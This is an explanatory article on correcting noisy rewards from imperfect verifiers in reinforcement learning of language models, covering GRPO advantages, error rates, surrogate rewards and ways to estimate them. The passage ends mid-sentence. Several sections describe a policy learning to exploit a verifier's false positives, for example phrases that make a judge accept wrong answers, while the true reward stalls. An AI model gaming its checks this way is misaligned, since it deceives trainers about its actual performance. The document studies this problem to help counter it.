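# Correcting noisy rewards in reinforcement learning from verifiers

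## Verifiers, rewards and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program, instead of a person, mark its answers. The model attempts a maths problem many times, the program compares each final answer with an answer key, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The marking program makes mistakes, and the model learns from those too. Reward correction uses statistical methods to estimate how often the program errs, then adjusts the rewards, or the weight each response carries, so that the errors cancel out over many responses.

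### One step of training

The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The *verifier* checks each response. It may be a matcher that compares a final answer with a key, a test suite that runs a program, or a second language model acting as judge. The *reward* is a number assigned to the response, here 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not.

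For any response, we can compute the small change to the model's parameters that would make that response more probable. A *policy-gradient update* takes this change for each sampled response, multiplies it by a number that represents how good the response was, and adds up the results. A positive multiplier makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The multiplier is the update's only information about quality, which is why errors in the reward matter so much.

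Trainers can use the raw reward as the multiplier, but they usually subtract a baseline from it first. A baseline that does not depend on the response makes the updates less erratic without changing their average, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and no update can raise them all at once. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*, and it measures how much better a response did than expected.

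Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward instead. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one step into four stages:

1. Sample a group of G responses (also called rollouts) to one prompt.
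2. Have the verifier score each one.
3. Turn the scores into advantages by comparing each response with its group.
4. Update the parameters, pushing toward responses with positive advantages and away from those with negative ones.

Write m for the group's mean reward and s for its standard deviation. The GRPO advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

and the Dr. GRPO advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − m.

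Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They removed the division by s, arguing that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. They also removed the division by response length, which had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers.

Suppose a prompt has four responses, of which A and B are correct and C and D are incorrect. A perfect verifier returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean m and standard deviation s are both 0.5. If the verifier wrongly rejects B, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, m drops to 0.25, and s drops to √3/4, or about 0.43.

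| Response | Reward, perfect verifier | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Reward, B wrongly rejected | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B (correct) | 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C (incorrect) | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D (incorrect) | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

B's advantage changes sign, so the update now pushes the policy away from a correct answer. The other three advantages also change, because each depends on the whole group. A's advantage is larger than it should be, and C and D are penalized too little.

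When all the verdicts in a group agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy update. (GRPO's formula becomes 0/0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Four wrong answers to a hard question should therefore have no effect on the policy. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of them, the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and that answer receives an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO, the largest possible in a group of four.

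Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula for how far such a group moves the policy. When k of its G responses are accepted, the group's update is the average direction of the accepted responses minus that of the rejected ones, multiplied by s = √(k(G − k))/G under GRPO and by s² under Dr. GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. At that size, the formula gives a group with one accepted response about a quarter of the multiplier of an evenly split group under GRPO, and about a sixteenth under Dr. GRPO. So a lone false acceptance on a hard prompt has relatively more effect under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

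### False positives and false negatives

The *true reward*, r∗, is the verdict a perfect verifier would give, and the *observed reward*, r̃, is the verdict the actual verifier gives. The designer partly decides what counts as true. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, the verifier makes an error when it accepts a right answer reached through flawed steps.

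A *false negative* is a correct response that the verifier rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3. *TinyV* (2025) lists false negatives caused by smaller differences, such as the spaces inside "f(x) = 2 x" or an answer of ∞ where the key has +∞.

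A *false positive* is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and a program starts its running maximum at zero. The program gives the wrong result for any list that contains only negative numbers. If the tests use only positive numbers, it passes every time the policy writes it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) mentions language-model judges that accept wrong solutions because they contain a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step."

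Two rates describe how often each error happens. The *false positive rate*, ρ+, is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, given that the response is incorrect. The *false negative rate*, ρ−, is the probability that it rejects a response, given that the response is correct. Together they fill a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each observed reward for each true one:

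| | Observed reward 0 | Observed reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 0 | 1 − ρ+ | ρ+ |
| True reward 1 | ρ− | 1 − ρ− |

Each row adds up to 1. The quantity J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the gap between how often the verifier accepts correct responses and how often it accepts incorrect ones. (It is also the determinant of the matrix.) With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.1. The gap is 0.7, where a perfect verifier would give 1. In general, the average observed reward for a response is

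E[r̃ | r∗] = ρ+ + J · r∗.

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true reward scaled by J. If the errors are of the simplest kind, the average Dr. GRPO update in this example points in the same direction as the error-free update and is 70% as long. GRPO is more complicated because the errors also change the standard deviation it divides by. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

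A false positive rate of 0.1 means that the verifier accepts a tenth of incorrect responses, but a much larger share of the responses it accepts can be wrong. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and produces 1,000 responses to it. If the false negative rate is 0.2, the verifier accepts 40 of the 50 correct responses and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones, so about 70% of the responses it accepts are wrong. The average update still favours correct answers, because the verifier is eight times as likely to accept a correct response as an incorrect one.

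### Random and systematic errors

That arithmetic assumes that every incorrect response has the same chance of being accepted. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *random* when its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the prompt or the way the response is written. Statisticians also call such errors class-conditional. An error is *systematic* when its probability also depends on the prompt or on some feature of the response.

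"Random" is an odd description of most verifiers' errors, since a string matcher run twice on the same answer returns the same verdict. Modeling the errors as random assumes that whatever causes them is unrelated to anything the policy could change. Cai and colleagues model the verifier as a noisy channel with one rate for each kind of error. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates vary from prompt to prompt but draw the errors independently of the response. The examples both papers open with, unreduced fractions and persuasive phrases, fit this assumption badly because those errors depend on how the response is written.

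The distinction matters because the rates of systematic errors can change during training even when the verifier doesn't. Say that a fifth of the policy's correct answers are unreduced fractions, and that the matcher rejects all of these and no other correct answer. Then ρ− is 0.2. Training penalises unreduced fractions, so the policy writes fewer of them and ρ− falls toward zero. With false positives, the rate ρ+ rises instead. For example, if a certain opening phrase makes the judge accept wrong answers, training rewards the phrase and the policy uses it more. A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger in this way is *exploitable*. The policy can't learn to trigger or avoid random errors, so their rates stay constant.

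For this reason, Egashira and colleagues track both the average reward that the imperfect verifier gives during training and the average *oracle reward*, which a trusted checker assigns to the same responses. The verifier's reward can keep rising after the oracle reward has stalled or begun to fall, and a trainer who watches only the verifier's reward will not notice.

Errors tied to the prompt give the policy less to exploit, since it does not choose its prompts. They can still be very unevenly spread across prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of incomplete test suites, found that close to half of the undeserved reward in one training run went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a static check can predict.

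Common training practice sometimes assumes that the verifier is accurate. *DeepSeekMath* included a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting model. One traditional reason for the penalty is that a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a rule-based verifier removes this concern. Their argument holds for a verifier that correctly judges every response the policy might write, but not for one with an exploitable flaw, because a policy that can move further from its starting model has more freedom to find the flaw.

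### Where the idea of correction comes from

The method predates RLVR. It comes from supervised learning, where a classifier learns from labelled examples and some of the labels are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) covers labels that flip at random, with a probability that depends on the true class. It modifies the loss (the penalty a classifier tries to minimise) so that its average over the flips equals the loss on the true label. A learner that sees only noisy labels can then minimise the loss on the true labels, given enough data and flip rates for the two classes that sum to less than one.

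Wang, Liu and Li (2020) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, first circulated in 2018. They replace each observed reward with a *surrogate* whose average equals the true reward, and their confusion matrix can have more than two reward levels. Some assumption of this kind about the noise is unavoidable, since an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which they cite, shows that unrestricted corruption can mislead every learner. Unlike a classifier's fixed examples, the responses that the verifier judges change during training because the policy generates them, so a confusion matrix that was accurate at the start may become inaccurate.

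Notation differs between papers, so anyone copying a formula should check which error each symbol refers to. The symbols ρ+ and ρ− come from El Mansouri and colleagues, where the sign marks the mistaken verdict, so ρ+ is the false positive rate and ρ− the false negative rate. In Wang and colleagues, the sign marks the true reward, so e+ is the false negative rate and e− the false positive rate. Natarajan and colleagues follow the same convention as Wang and colleagues, with ρ+1 and ρ−1. Rad and colleagues write δFP and δFN, and Cai and colleagues use ρ0 for false positives and ρ1 for false negatives.

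Someone about to train on a verifier needs to know how often it errs on the responses this policy writes, in which direction, and whether the errors depend on what the response looks like. Direction matters because a matcher that rejects 30% of correct answers and a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect ones both have J = 0.7 but call for different remedies. If the errors depend on what the response looks like, two rates describe the verifier poorly, and a correction built on them may miss the problem entirely. The next choice is whether to correct the reward or repair the checker. For a matcher that fails on 12/36, the repair may be one line of code that reduces fractions.

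## Building an unbiased reward when the error rates are known

A trainer who knows both of a verifier's error rates can correct the reward without knowing which acceptances and rejections are wrong. Wang and colleagues replace the rewards of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection with two other values, chosen so that, with the verifier's mistakes included, a correct response earns 1 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.

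### Solving for the two values

Let a be the reward for an accepted response and b the reward for a rejected one. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability 1 − ρ− and an incorrect one with probability ρ+, so the requirements are

(1 − ρ−)·a + ρ−·b = 1 for correct responses

ρ+·a + (1 − ρ+)·b = 0 for incorrect responses.

The requirement for incorrect responses gives b = −ρ+·a/(1 − ρ+). Substituting this into the requirement for correct responses and simplifying leaves

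a = (1 − ρ+)/J and b = −ρ+/J.

The formula r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+)/J gives both values of the surrogate r̂. Cai and colleagues call using this formula to train language models *backward correction*.

Take a verifier with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3. Then J is 0.6, an accepted response earns 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.6, or about −0.167. The averages come out as they should:

- correct response: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1.05 − 0.05 = 1
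- incorrect response: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0

The corrected reward is wrong for every individual response, and the errors cancel only over many responses. For example, an incorrect response that the verifier accepts now receives 1.5, which is further from the correct reward than the uncorrected 1.

They also cancel only when averaged over all correct responses. The matcher that rejects unreduced fractions, which make up a fifth of all correct answers, has J = 0.8 if it never accepts a wrong answer, so accepted answers receive a reward of 1.25 and rejected ones receive 0. Correct answers receive 1 on average, but training still discourages unreduced fractions because they always receive 0.

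The same two equations also work when the true rewards are not 0 and 1. If a correct response has true reward r₊ and an incorrect one has r₋, the unbiased reward is ((1 − ρ+)·r₊ − ρ−·r₋)/J for an acceptance and ((1 − ρ−)·r₋ − ρ+·r₊)/J for a rejection.

### More than two reward levels

A judge might award 0, 1 or 2 points. With M levels there are M surrogate values to find and M requirements, one for each true level. Put the true rewards in a vector R, the surrogate values in a vector R̂, and the error probabilities in the confusion matrix C, with one row for each true level. The requirements are then C·R̂ = R, and the solution is

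R̂ = C⁻¹·R.

This works whenever C has an inverse. C has no inverse if, for instance, two true levels produce the same mix of observed levels, in which case no reward scheme could separate them.

Suppose the judge scores responses worth 0 or 1 correctly but gives 0 points to 60% of the responses worth 2:

| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
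| True 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The top two rows fix the surrogates for an observed 0 and an observed 1 at 0 and 1. The bottom row then requires 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × R̂₂ = 2, so the surrogate for an observed 2 is 5. It exceeds the true reward of 2 to offset the 60% of excellent responses that the judge scores as 0.

For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues cut the range into intervals and treat each one as a reward level whose value is the interval's midpoint. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but enlarge the matrix. With seventeen intervals, there are 272 separate error probabilities.

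### When the correction changes the best policy

With two reward levels and one verdict per response, the correction doesn't change the best policy if J is positive. The average observed reward, ρ+ + J·r∗, is already higher for correct responses, and the surrogate only subtracts a constant and divides by J. A trainer could get the same average update by changing the learning rate. GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so subtracting the constant has no further effect there. If J is negative, the average observed reward is higher for incorrect responses, and dividing by J restores the correct order.

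For the same reason, the exact error rates matter little here. A trainer who uses somewhat wrong values for ρ+ and ρ− still subtracts a constant from the reward and divides by a positive number, so correct responses still earn more on average than incorrect ones.

Much of reinforcement learning, however, concerns tasks with many steps and a reward at each one. The policy tries to maximise the total reward over an *episode*, which is one complete attempt at the task. With levels r₊ and r₋, the average observed reward at each step is J times the true reward, plus a constant c = ρ+·r₊ + ρ−·r₋. Over an episode of T steps, the total is J times the true total, plus c·T. If all episodes are equally long, c·T is the same for every policy and doesn't affect which one is best. If the policy can influence the length, c·T gives it an incentive to continue when c is positive and to stop when c is negative.

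In CartPole, a standard test task, uncorrected errors can make failure the best policy. The policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls. Suppose errors turn each +1 into −1 with probability 0.7. The average observed reward per step is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so balancing for 200 steps earns −80 on average, while dropping the pole after 10 steps earns −4. The best policy under the observed reward is therefore to let the pole fall, even though J is positive, at 0.3. The surrogate gives 5.67 for an observed +1 and −1 for an observed −1, which averages +1 per step and makes balancing the best policy again.

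False positives can cause the opposite problem. In a maze, reaching the exit might earn 1 and end the episode, while every other step earns 0. If ρ+ is 0.1, an agent that wanders for twenty steps collects 2 on average, twice the reward for reaching the exit.

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof assumes that episodes never end, so that every policy collects the same total from the constant. It therefore does not cover tasks like CartPole, where a policy can end the episode early. This is usually not a problem when training a language model on a verifier's verdicts, because each episode is one response with one verdict at the end.

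When the reward has three or more levels, noise can put even single responses in the wrong order. The judge who scores 60% of the responses worth 2 as 0 gives them 0.8 points on average, less than a response worth 1 receives. A policy trained on the raw scores would therefore learn to write responses worth 1 instead of 2. The surrogate reward restores the averages to 1 and 2.

Errors can change the spacing between reward levels even when they preserve the order. Suppose the judge's only error is to score 40% of the responses worth 2 as 0, so that they average 1.2 points. A safe approach always produces a response worth 1, while a risky one produces a 2 in 60% of cases and a 0 otherwise. The risky approach is truly worth 1.2, but its average observed score is 0.72, so the policy would choose the safe one. Some patterns of error keep the levels evenly spaced. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*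 describes one in which each wrong score has the same probability whatever the true level. If a judge mistakenly awards 0, 1 and 2 points with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, then the true levels 0, 1 and 2 average 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The steps between levels shrink to 0.6 but remain equal, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The ranking can also fail when error rates differ between actions. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies this in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and learns from the rewards. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time but half of its successes go unseen, while action B succeeds 40% of the time and all of its successes are seen. The observed averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so a naive learner settles on B. A learner who knows each action's error rates can correct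 each average separately, dividing A's 0.3 by 0.5 to recover 0.6. The rates in the paper's setting are known, unlike those of a faulty verifier, because they are part of the system's design. Users of a recommender system protect their privacy by misreporting, with a set probability, whether they liked an item.

### What the correction guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove their main convergence result for Q-learning, a classic method that keeps a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After every step, the method moves one entry toward the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of the best next action:

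Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r̂ + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With the surrogate r̂ in place of the true reward, the table converges with probability 1 to the same values as with error-free rewards. The update adds the reward to its other terms, so the surrogate's errors average out over repeated visits.

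The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a known, invertible confusion matrix. For every entry in the table, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so the learner must keep trying every action in every state. The errors may depend on the state if the learner knows a separate matrix for each state. A language model has far too many possible responses to tabulate or revisit, so the theorem is a reason to trust the surrogate's average but does not guarantee anything about neural-network training.

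### The cost in variance and samples

The surrogate's two values lie 1/J apart, so the reward for a given response varies widely. Its variance is ρ−(1 − ρ−)/J² for a correct response and ρ+(1 − ρ+)/J² for an incorrect one. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, these variances are 0.58 and 0.25, compared with zero for a perfect verifier. Both grow without limit as J approaches zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with M reward levels and a largest reward of R_max, the surrogate's overall variance is at least that of the true reward and at most M²·R²_max/det(C)². With two levels, det(C) equals J. In the running example, the upper bound is about 11, while the actual variance for a policy that is right half the time is 0.67, so the bound is loose.

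The correction does not cause all of this. With two levels and a single verdict, dividing by J scales the signal and the noise equally. For a correct response, the raw verdict has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the gap between the averages for correct and incorrect responses is 0.6. The surrogate's standard deviation is 0.76 and its gap is 1. The ratio of gap to standard deviation is the same, so the learner needs the same number of samples either way to tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

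Results on bandits support this. Gajane and colleagues measure *regret*, the reward a learner loses by not choosing the best action every time, and prove a lower limit on it for any algorithm that learns efficiently across all such problems. The limit depends on how easily the learner can tell an action's observed average reward from the average it would show if it were as good as the best action. Errors shrink the gap between these averages to J times its original size, and when the gap is small, the information in each observation shrinks with the square of the gap. Their algorithms reach the lower limit, and their regret grows at most in proportion to 1/J². If users report their true opinion 73% of the time, whether it is positive or negative, J is 0.46 and this upper limit on regret is about 4.7 times as high as with honest reports.

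Wang and colleagues find the same factor for a version of Q-learning that collects its samples in batches. The number of samples sufficient to come within a chosen distance of the best policy is proportional to 1/det(C)². A verifier with J = 0.6 multiplies that number by 2.8, and one with J = 0.2 multiplies it by 25. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* proves an equivalent bound for a reward that doesn't use the error rates. It subtracts a randomly drawn observed reward from each observed reward, which removes the constant on average and leaves the true reward scaled by J. Finding 1/J² in both bounds is further evidence that the extra samples are needed because of the noise, not the rescaling.

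With many levels, the determinant makes the problem look worse than it is. Suppose there are 17 reward levels from −16 to 0, and the highest and lowest are swapped 30% of the time, as are the second highest and second lowest, and so on inward. Each of the eight pairs contributes a factor of 0.4, so the determinant is about 0.0007, and the bound allows for more than two million times as many samples. But the surrogate values only run from −28 to 12, a range two and a half times as wide as that of the true rewards.

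To reduce the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest a weighted mix of the raw reward and the surrogate. Their main formula puts the weight η on the raw reward, but their algorithm and experiments put it on the surrogate, so η = 1 there means full correction. With two levels and one verdict per response, mixing also just rescales the reward. It matters more in CartPole with a flip probability of 0.7, where the mixed reward averages −0.4 + 1.4η per step, so balancing earns a positive average reward only once η exceeds about 0.29. An even mix cuts the standard deviation from 3.1 to 2.0, but it also cuts the average from 1 to 0.3, which is a poor trade in this case.

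### Early experiments on control tasks and video games

Wang and colleagues tested the surrogate on small control tasks and Atari games, years before anyone trained language models on verifier verdicts at scale. They injected the errors themselves, so they knew the true error rates. A weight ω sets the amount of noise through C = (1 − ω)·I + ω·N, where I is the error-free matrix and N describes the errors. With two reward levels and symmetric noise, N swaps the levels, so ω is the probability of a flip and J = 1 − 2ω. At ω = 0.5, J is 0 and the observed reward carries no information about the true one. At ω = 0.7, J is −0.4 and the observed reward is wrong more often than right, but a learner that knows this can treat each observed reward as its opposite.

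In CartPole every true reward is +1, and ω is the probability that the learner sees −1 instead. Episodes stop after 200 steps, so the best possible score is 200. The table gives average scores for five learning algorithms, first with the raw reward and then with the surrogate reward computed from the known error rates.

| ω | Average raw reward per step | Q-learning | Cross-entropy method | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
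|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.8 | 170 → 166 | 98 → 109 | 165 → 174 | 187 → 200 | 188 → 181 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 135 → 149 | 29 → 86 | 144 → 152 | 173 → 175 | 169 → 199 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 57 → 178 | 19 → 87 | 13 → 151 | 17 → 186 | 12 → 195 |

The pattern fits the argument about episode length. While the average raw reward per step is positive, four of the five algorithms learn to balance the pole reasonably well without the correction. Once the average turns negative, they learn to drop the pole, and the correction prevents this. The fifth, the cross-entropy method, already does badly at ω = 0.3.

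Wang and colleagues also tested smoothing the rewards with a running average, which reduces variance but doesn't remove bias. They used it both in place of the correction and on top of it, this time with estimated error rates. At ω = 0.7, DQN scored 16 with smoothing alone, 189 with the correction alone and 196 with both. Smoothing alone gives the learner a more precise estimate of the biased mean reward, −0.4, so the learner still maximises the wrong quantity.

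In Pendulum, the policy swings a pendulum upright and earns a continuous reward between about −16 and 0, which the experimenters divided into 17 levels. One learner, DDPG, was trained with errors that changed each level to one particular other level. At ω = 0.7, it scored −8.76 with the raw reward and −1.09 with the surrogate. Another, NAF, was trained with errors that could change any level to any other, and the surrogate raised its score from −7.35 to −2.26.

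Wang and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on seven Atari games and tabulate average scores for five. With known rates, the surrogate raised scores in those five games by 70% at ω = 0.1, 120% at ω = 0.3 and 757% at ω = 0.7. With rates estimated by majority vote over repeated observations, the reported gains were 85%, 81% and 649%. The 649% gain is puzzling, since a majority vote over two levels should pick the wrong one when 70% of observations are wrong.

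These percentages compare scores summed over the five games, so the high-scoring games dominate. In Alien at ω = 0.1, the corrected learner scored slightly lower than the uncorrected one, 1,737 points against 1,835. The spread between runs also appears to be large. If the noise was symmetric, as the discussion of the results implies, the surrogate under known rates has the same distribution at ω = 0.3 and ω = 0.7, so the scores should differ only by chance. The totals are close, at about 12,300 and 12,800, but individual games differ more, with 4,172 against 4,970 in Phoenix and 728 against 493 in Seaquest. With three training runs per game as the default, differences of that size between other conditions mean little.

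Some learners trained on corrected rewards improved faster than learners trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues conjectured that adding noise and then removing its bias leads the policy to explore more, but they did not test this separately. Extra exploration may also explain why learners sometimes did better with estimated error rates than with known ones.

### Recovering the true level instead of inverting the matrix

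The surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so two observations of the same action in the same state can receive very different corrected values. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) instead trains a neural network, the reward critic, to predict the reward from the state and the action.

They first generalise the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing the reward range into intervals of equal width. In this model, an error moves the reward by a whole number of intervals but doesn't change its position within the interval. With intervals one unit wide, an error might turn 3.4 into 7.4. The model can approximate any error that keeps the reward in its range, and the approximation is off by at most one interval's width.

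The critic treats the problem as classification:

1. Note which interval each observed reward falls into.
2. Train the network to predict a probability for every interval from the state and action.
3. Take the most probable interval as the true one.
4. Shift the observed reward by the difference between the interval in which it fell and the predicted one.

With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, the predicted probabilities converge to the row of the confusion matrix for the true level. The correction then recovers the true reward exactly, with no variance, if the true interval is also the one observed most often. Chen and colleagues call this condition *mode-preserving*.

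The basic version, DRC, needs no confusion matrix, but it needs the reward range and the number of intervals. The general version, GDRC, estimates both. To estimate the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and looks for the number at which finer intervals stop making the prediction task harder in the expected way. It estimates the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of recent rewards.

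Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots, with three interval counts and four noise levels, for 48 settings with 50 training runs in each. DRC and GDRC each had the best score in their comparison group, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of the 48 settings. The strongest rival, a network that predicts the average observed reward, did so in 11 settings in DRC's group and 12 in GDRC's.

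The surrogate did poorly on some of these tasks even with the true confusion matrix. These are scores for three settings, all at the coarser interval counts:

| Task, intervals, noise level | Raw reward | Surrogate, true matrix | DRC | GDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 6, ω = 0.3 | 1,552 | 920 | 2,334 | 2,612 |
| Walker2d, 10, ω = 0.5 | 1,464 | 884 | 2,238 | 2,170 |
| Hopper, 10, ω = 0.7 | 1,448 | 2,338 | 2,714 | 2,438 |

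A reward that is right on average can thus be worse for learning than a biased one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the surrogate performs worse because it cannot use the state and action to remove noise. They also note that they did not tune the surrogate's scaling factor, so part of the gap may come from the experimental setup.

They also repeated the CartPole test, in a version with longer episodes. The surrogate with known rates scored higher than the raw reward at ω = 0.2 (382 against 313) and ω = 0.3 (352 against 278), but much lower at ω = 0.1 (264 against 394). DRC scored highest at every noise level. All four levels were below 0.5, where the raw reward still favors balancing, so the correction added variance but had no reversed incentive to fix.

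Their results are also relevant to the conjecture about exploration. In Hopper, PPO averaged 2,123 points with error-free rewards and about 2,700 with mild noise and no correction. Noise alone can evidently improve performance in Hopper, although comparable levels did not in HalfCheetah or Walker2d.

For a verifier with two verdicts, the mode-preserving condition requires both error rates to be below one half, while the surrogate requires only that J be nonzero. A strict checker that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 60% of correct ones has J = 0.4, and the surrogate corrects for its errors by assigning a reward of 2.5 to each acceptance. The critic would treat correct answers as wrong because the checker rejects most of them. It would fail in the same way with the judge who gives 0 points to 60% of the responses worth 2.

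## Measuring a verifier's error rates

The surrogate reward requires both error rates, which are not known in advance for a real verifier. Trainers can estimate them by observing the same reward many times, by running the verifier on responses whose correctness they know, or by having a second verifier recheck some of the first one's verdicts.

### Repeated observation

Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix without seeing any true rewards. They assume that a given action in a given state always earns the same true reward, so any variation in the observed reward must be error. Their procedure runs alongside training:

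1. Start with the error-free matrix, which leaves rewards unchanged.
2. Record every observed reward for each pair of state and action.
3. Once every pair has enough observations, take the most frequent reward for each pair as its true reward, breaking ties at random.
4. Among all pairs whose majority reward is level i, find the share of observations that equal level j. This share is the matrix entry for true level i and observed level j.
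5. Compute the surrogate rewards from the new matrix, and update the matrix as more observations arrive.

For example, if three actions have a majority reward of 1 and 24 of their 30 observations are 1, the estimated false negative rate is 0.2.

With few observations per pair, the estimated error rate is too low, because wrong observations are sometimes in the majority. If each observation is wrong with probability 0.3, on average only 21% of observations disagree with the majority when there are three per pair, and 25% when there are five. More observations fix this, unless most of them are wrong.

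The true reward must be deterministic because random rewards can't be distinguished from verifier errors. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest. A perfect verifier would report a reward of 1 in 70% of attempts. A verifier with a 30% false negative rate would do the same if the action always earned 1, so no number of observations can tell the two cases apart.

Language models meet this condition, since a given response to a given prompt is either correct or not. The procedure still fails for most of their verifiers, because they repeat their mistakes. If a string matcher misjudges a response, it does so on every check, so the vote is unanimous and the estimated error rate is zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that test suites likewise accept the same wrong programs every time those programs appear.

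Long responses also rarely repeat word for word, so there are no repeated verdicts to vote on. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with Atari games, where screens seldom repeat exactly, so they treated adjacent frames as one state. Pooling maths responses that give the same final answer would not help in the same way, because a matcher judges only that answer and its verdicts within each pool would still agree.

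A language-model judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same response. Repeated runs measure this inconsistency, but they do not reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently. Using several different judges helps less than using independent ones would, because different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine frontier models carries about as much information as two independent votes.

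### A labelled calibration set

With a set of responses already known to be correct or incorrect, estimating the rates is a matter of counting. El Mansouri and colleagues do this for reward models, which are networks that give each response a numerical score:

1. Set aside 20% of the problems, with their correct answers.
2. Corrupt half of the answers, by changing numbers in maths solutions or adding bugs to programs.
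3. Score all the answers with the reward model, and count a positive score as an acceptance.
4. Take the share of corrupted answers that the model accepts as ρ+, and the share of intact answers that it rejects as ρ−.
5. Train on the remaining problems, using this one pair of rates for every prompt.

Corrupting answers saves a lot of labelling. If a policy solves 95% of its problems, someone would have to check about 48,000 of its responses to find 2,400 incorrect ones.

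Artificial mistakes, however, may not resemble the policy's own. Altering one number in a solution usually makes it inconsistent with the next line. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that weak models often make surface-level errors of this kind, which judges catch easily. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, and judges accept far more of the resulting solutions. A false positive rate measured on corrupted answers is therefore probably too low for a capable policy. Similarly, if the correct answers in the set come from the dataset, the measured false negative rate may be too high, because a reward model might reject terse reference solutions more often than the policy's own correct work.

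Labelling a sample of the policy's responses avoids both problems, provided the sample is representative. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had people label 5,556 responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. An exact string matcher agreed with the human labels 75.9% of the time, and one that ignored differences in spacing and LaTeX commands agreed 89.5%. Xin balanced the sample across types of answer and across cases where the matchers agreed and disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary training data. To estimate error rates from such a sample, a trainer would have to weight each type by how often it occurs and count errors separately for correct and incorrect responses.

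### How accurate the estimates need to be

Suppose the trainer uses estimates ρ̂+ and Ĵ in place of the true values. The corrected reward then averages

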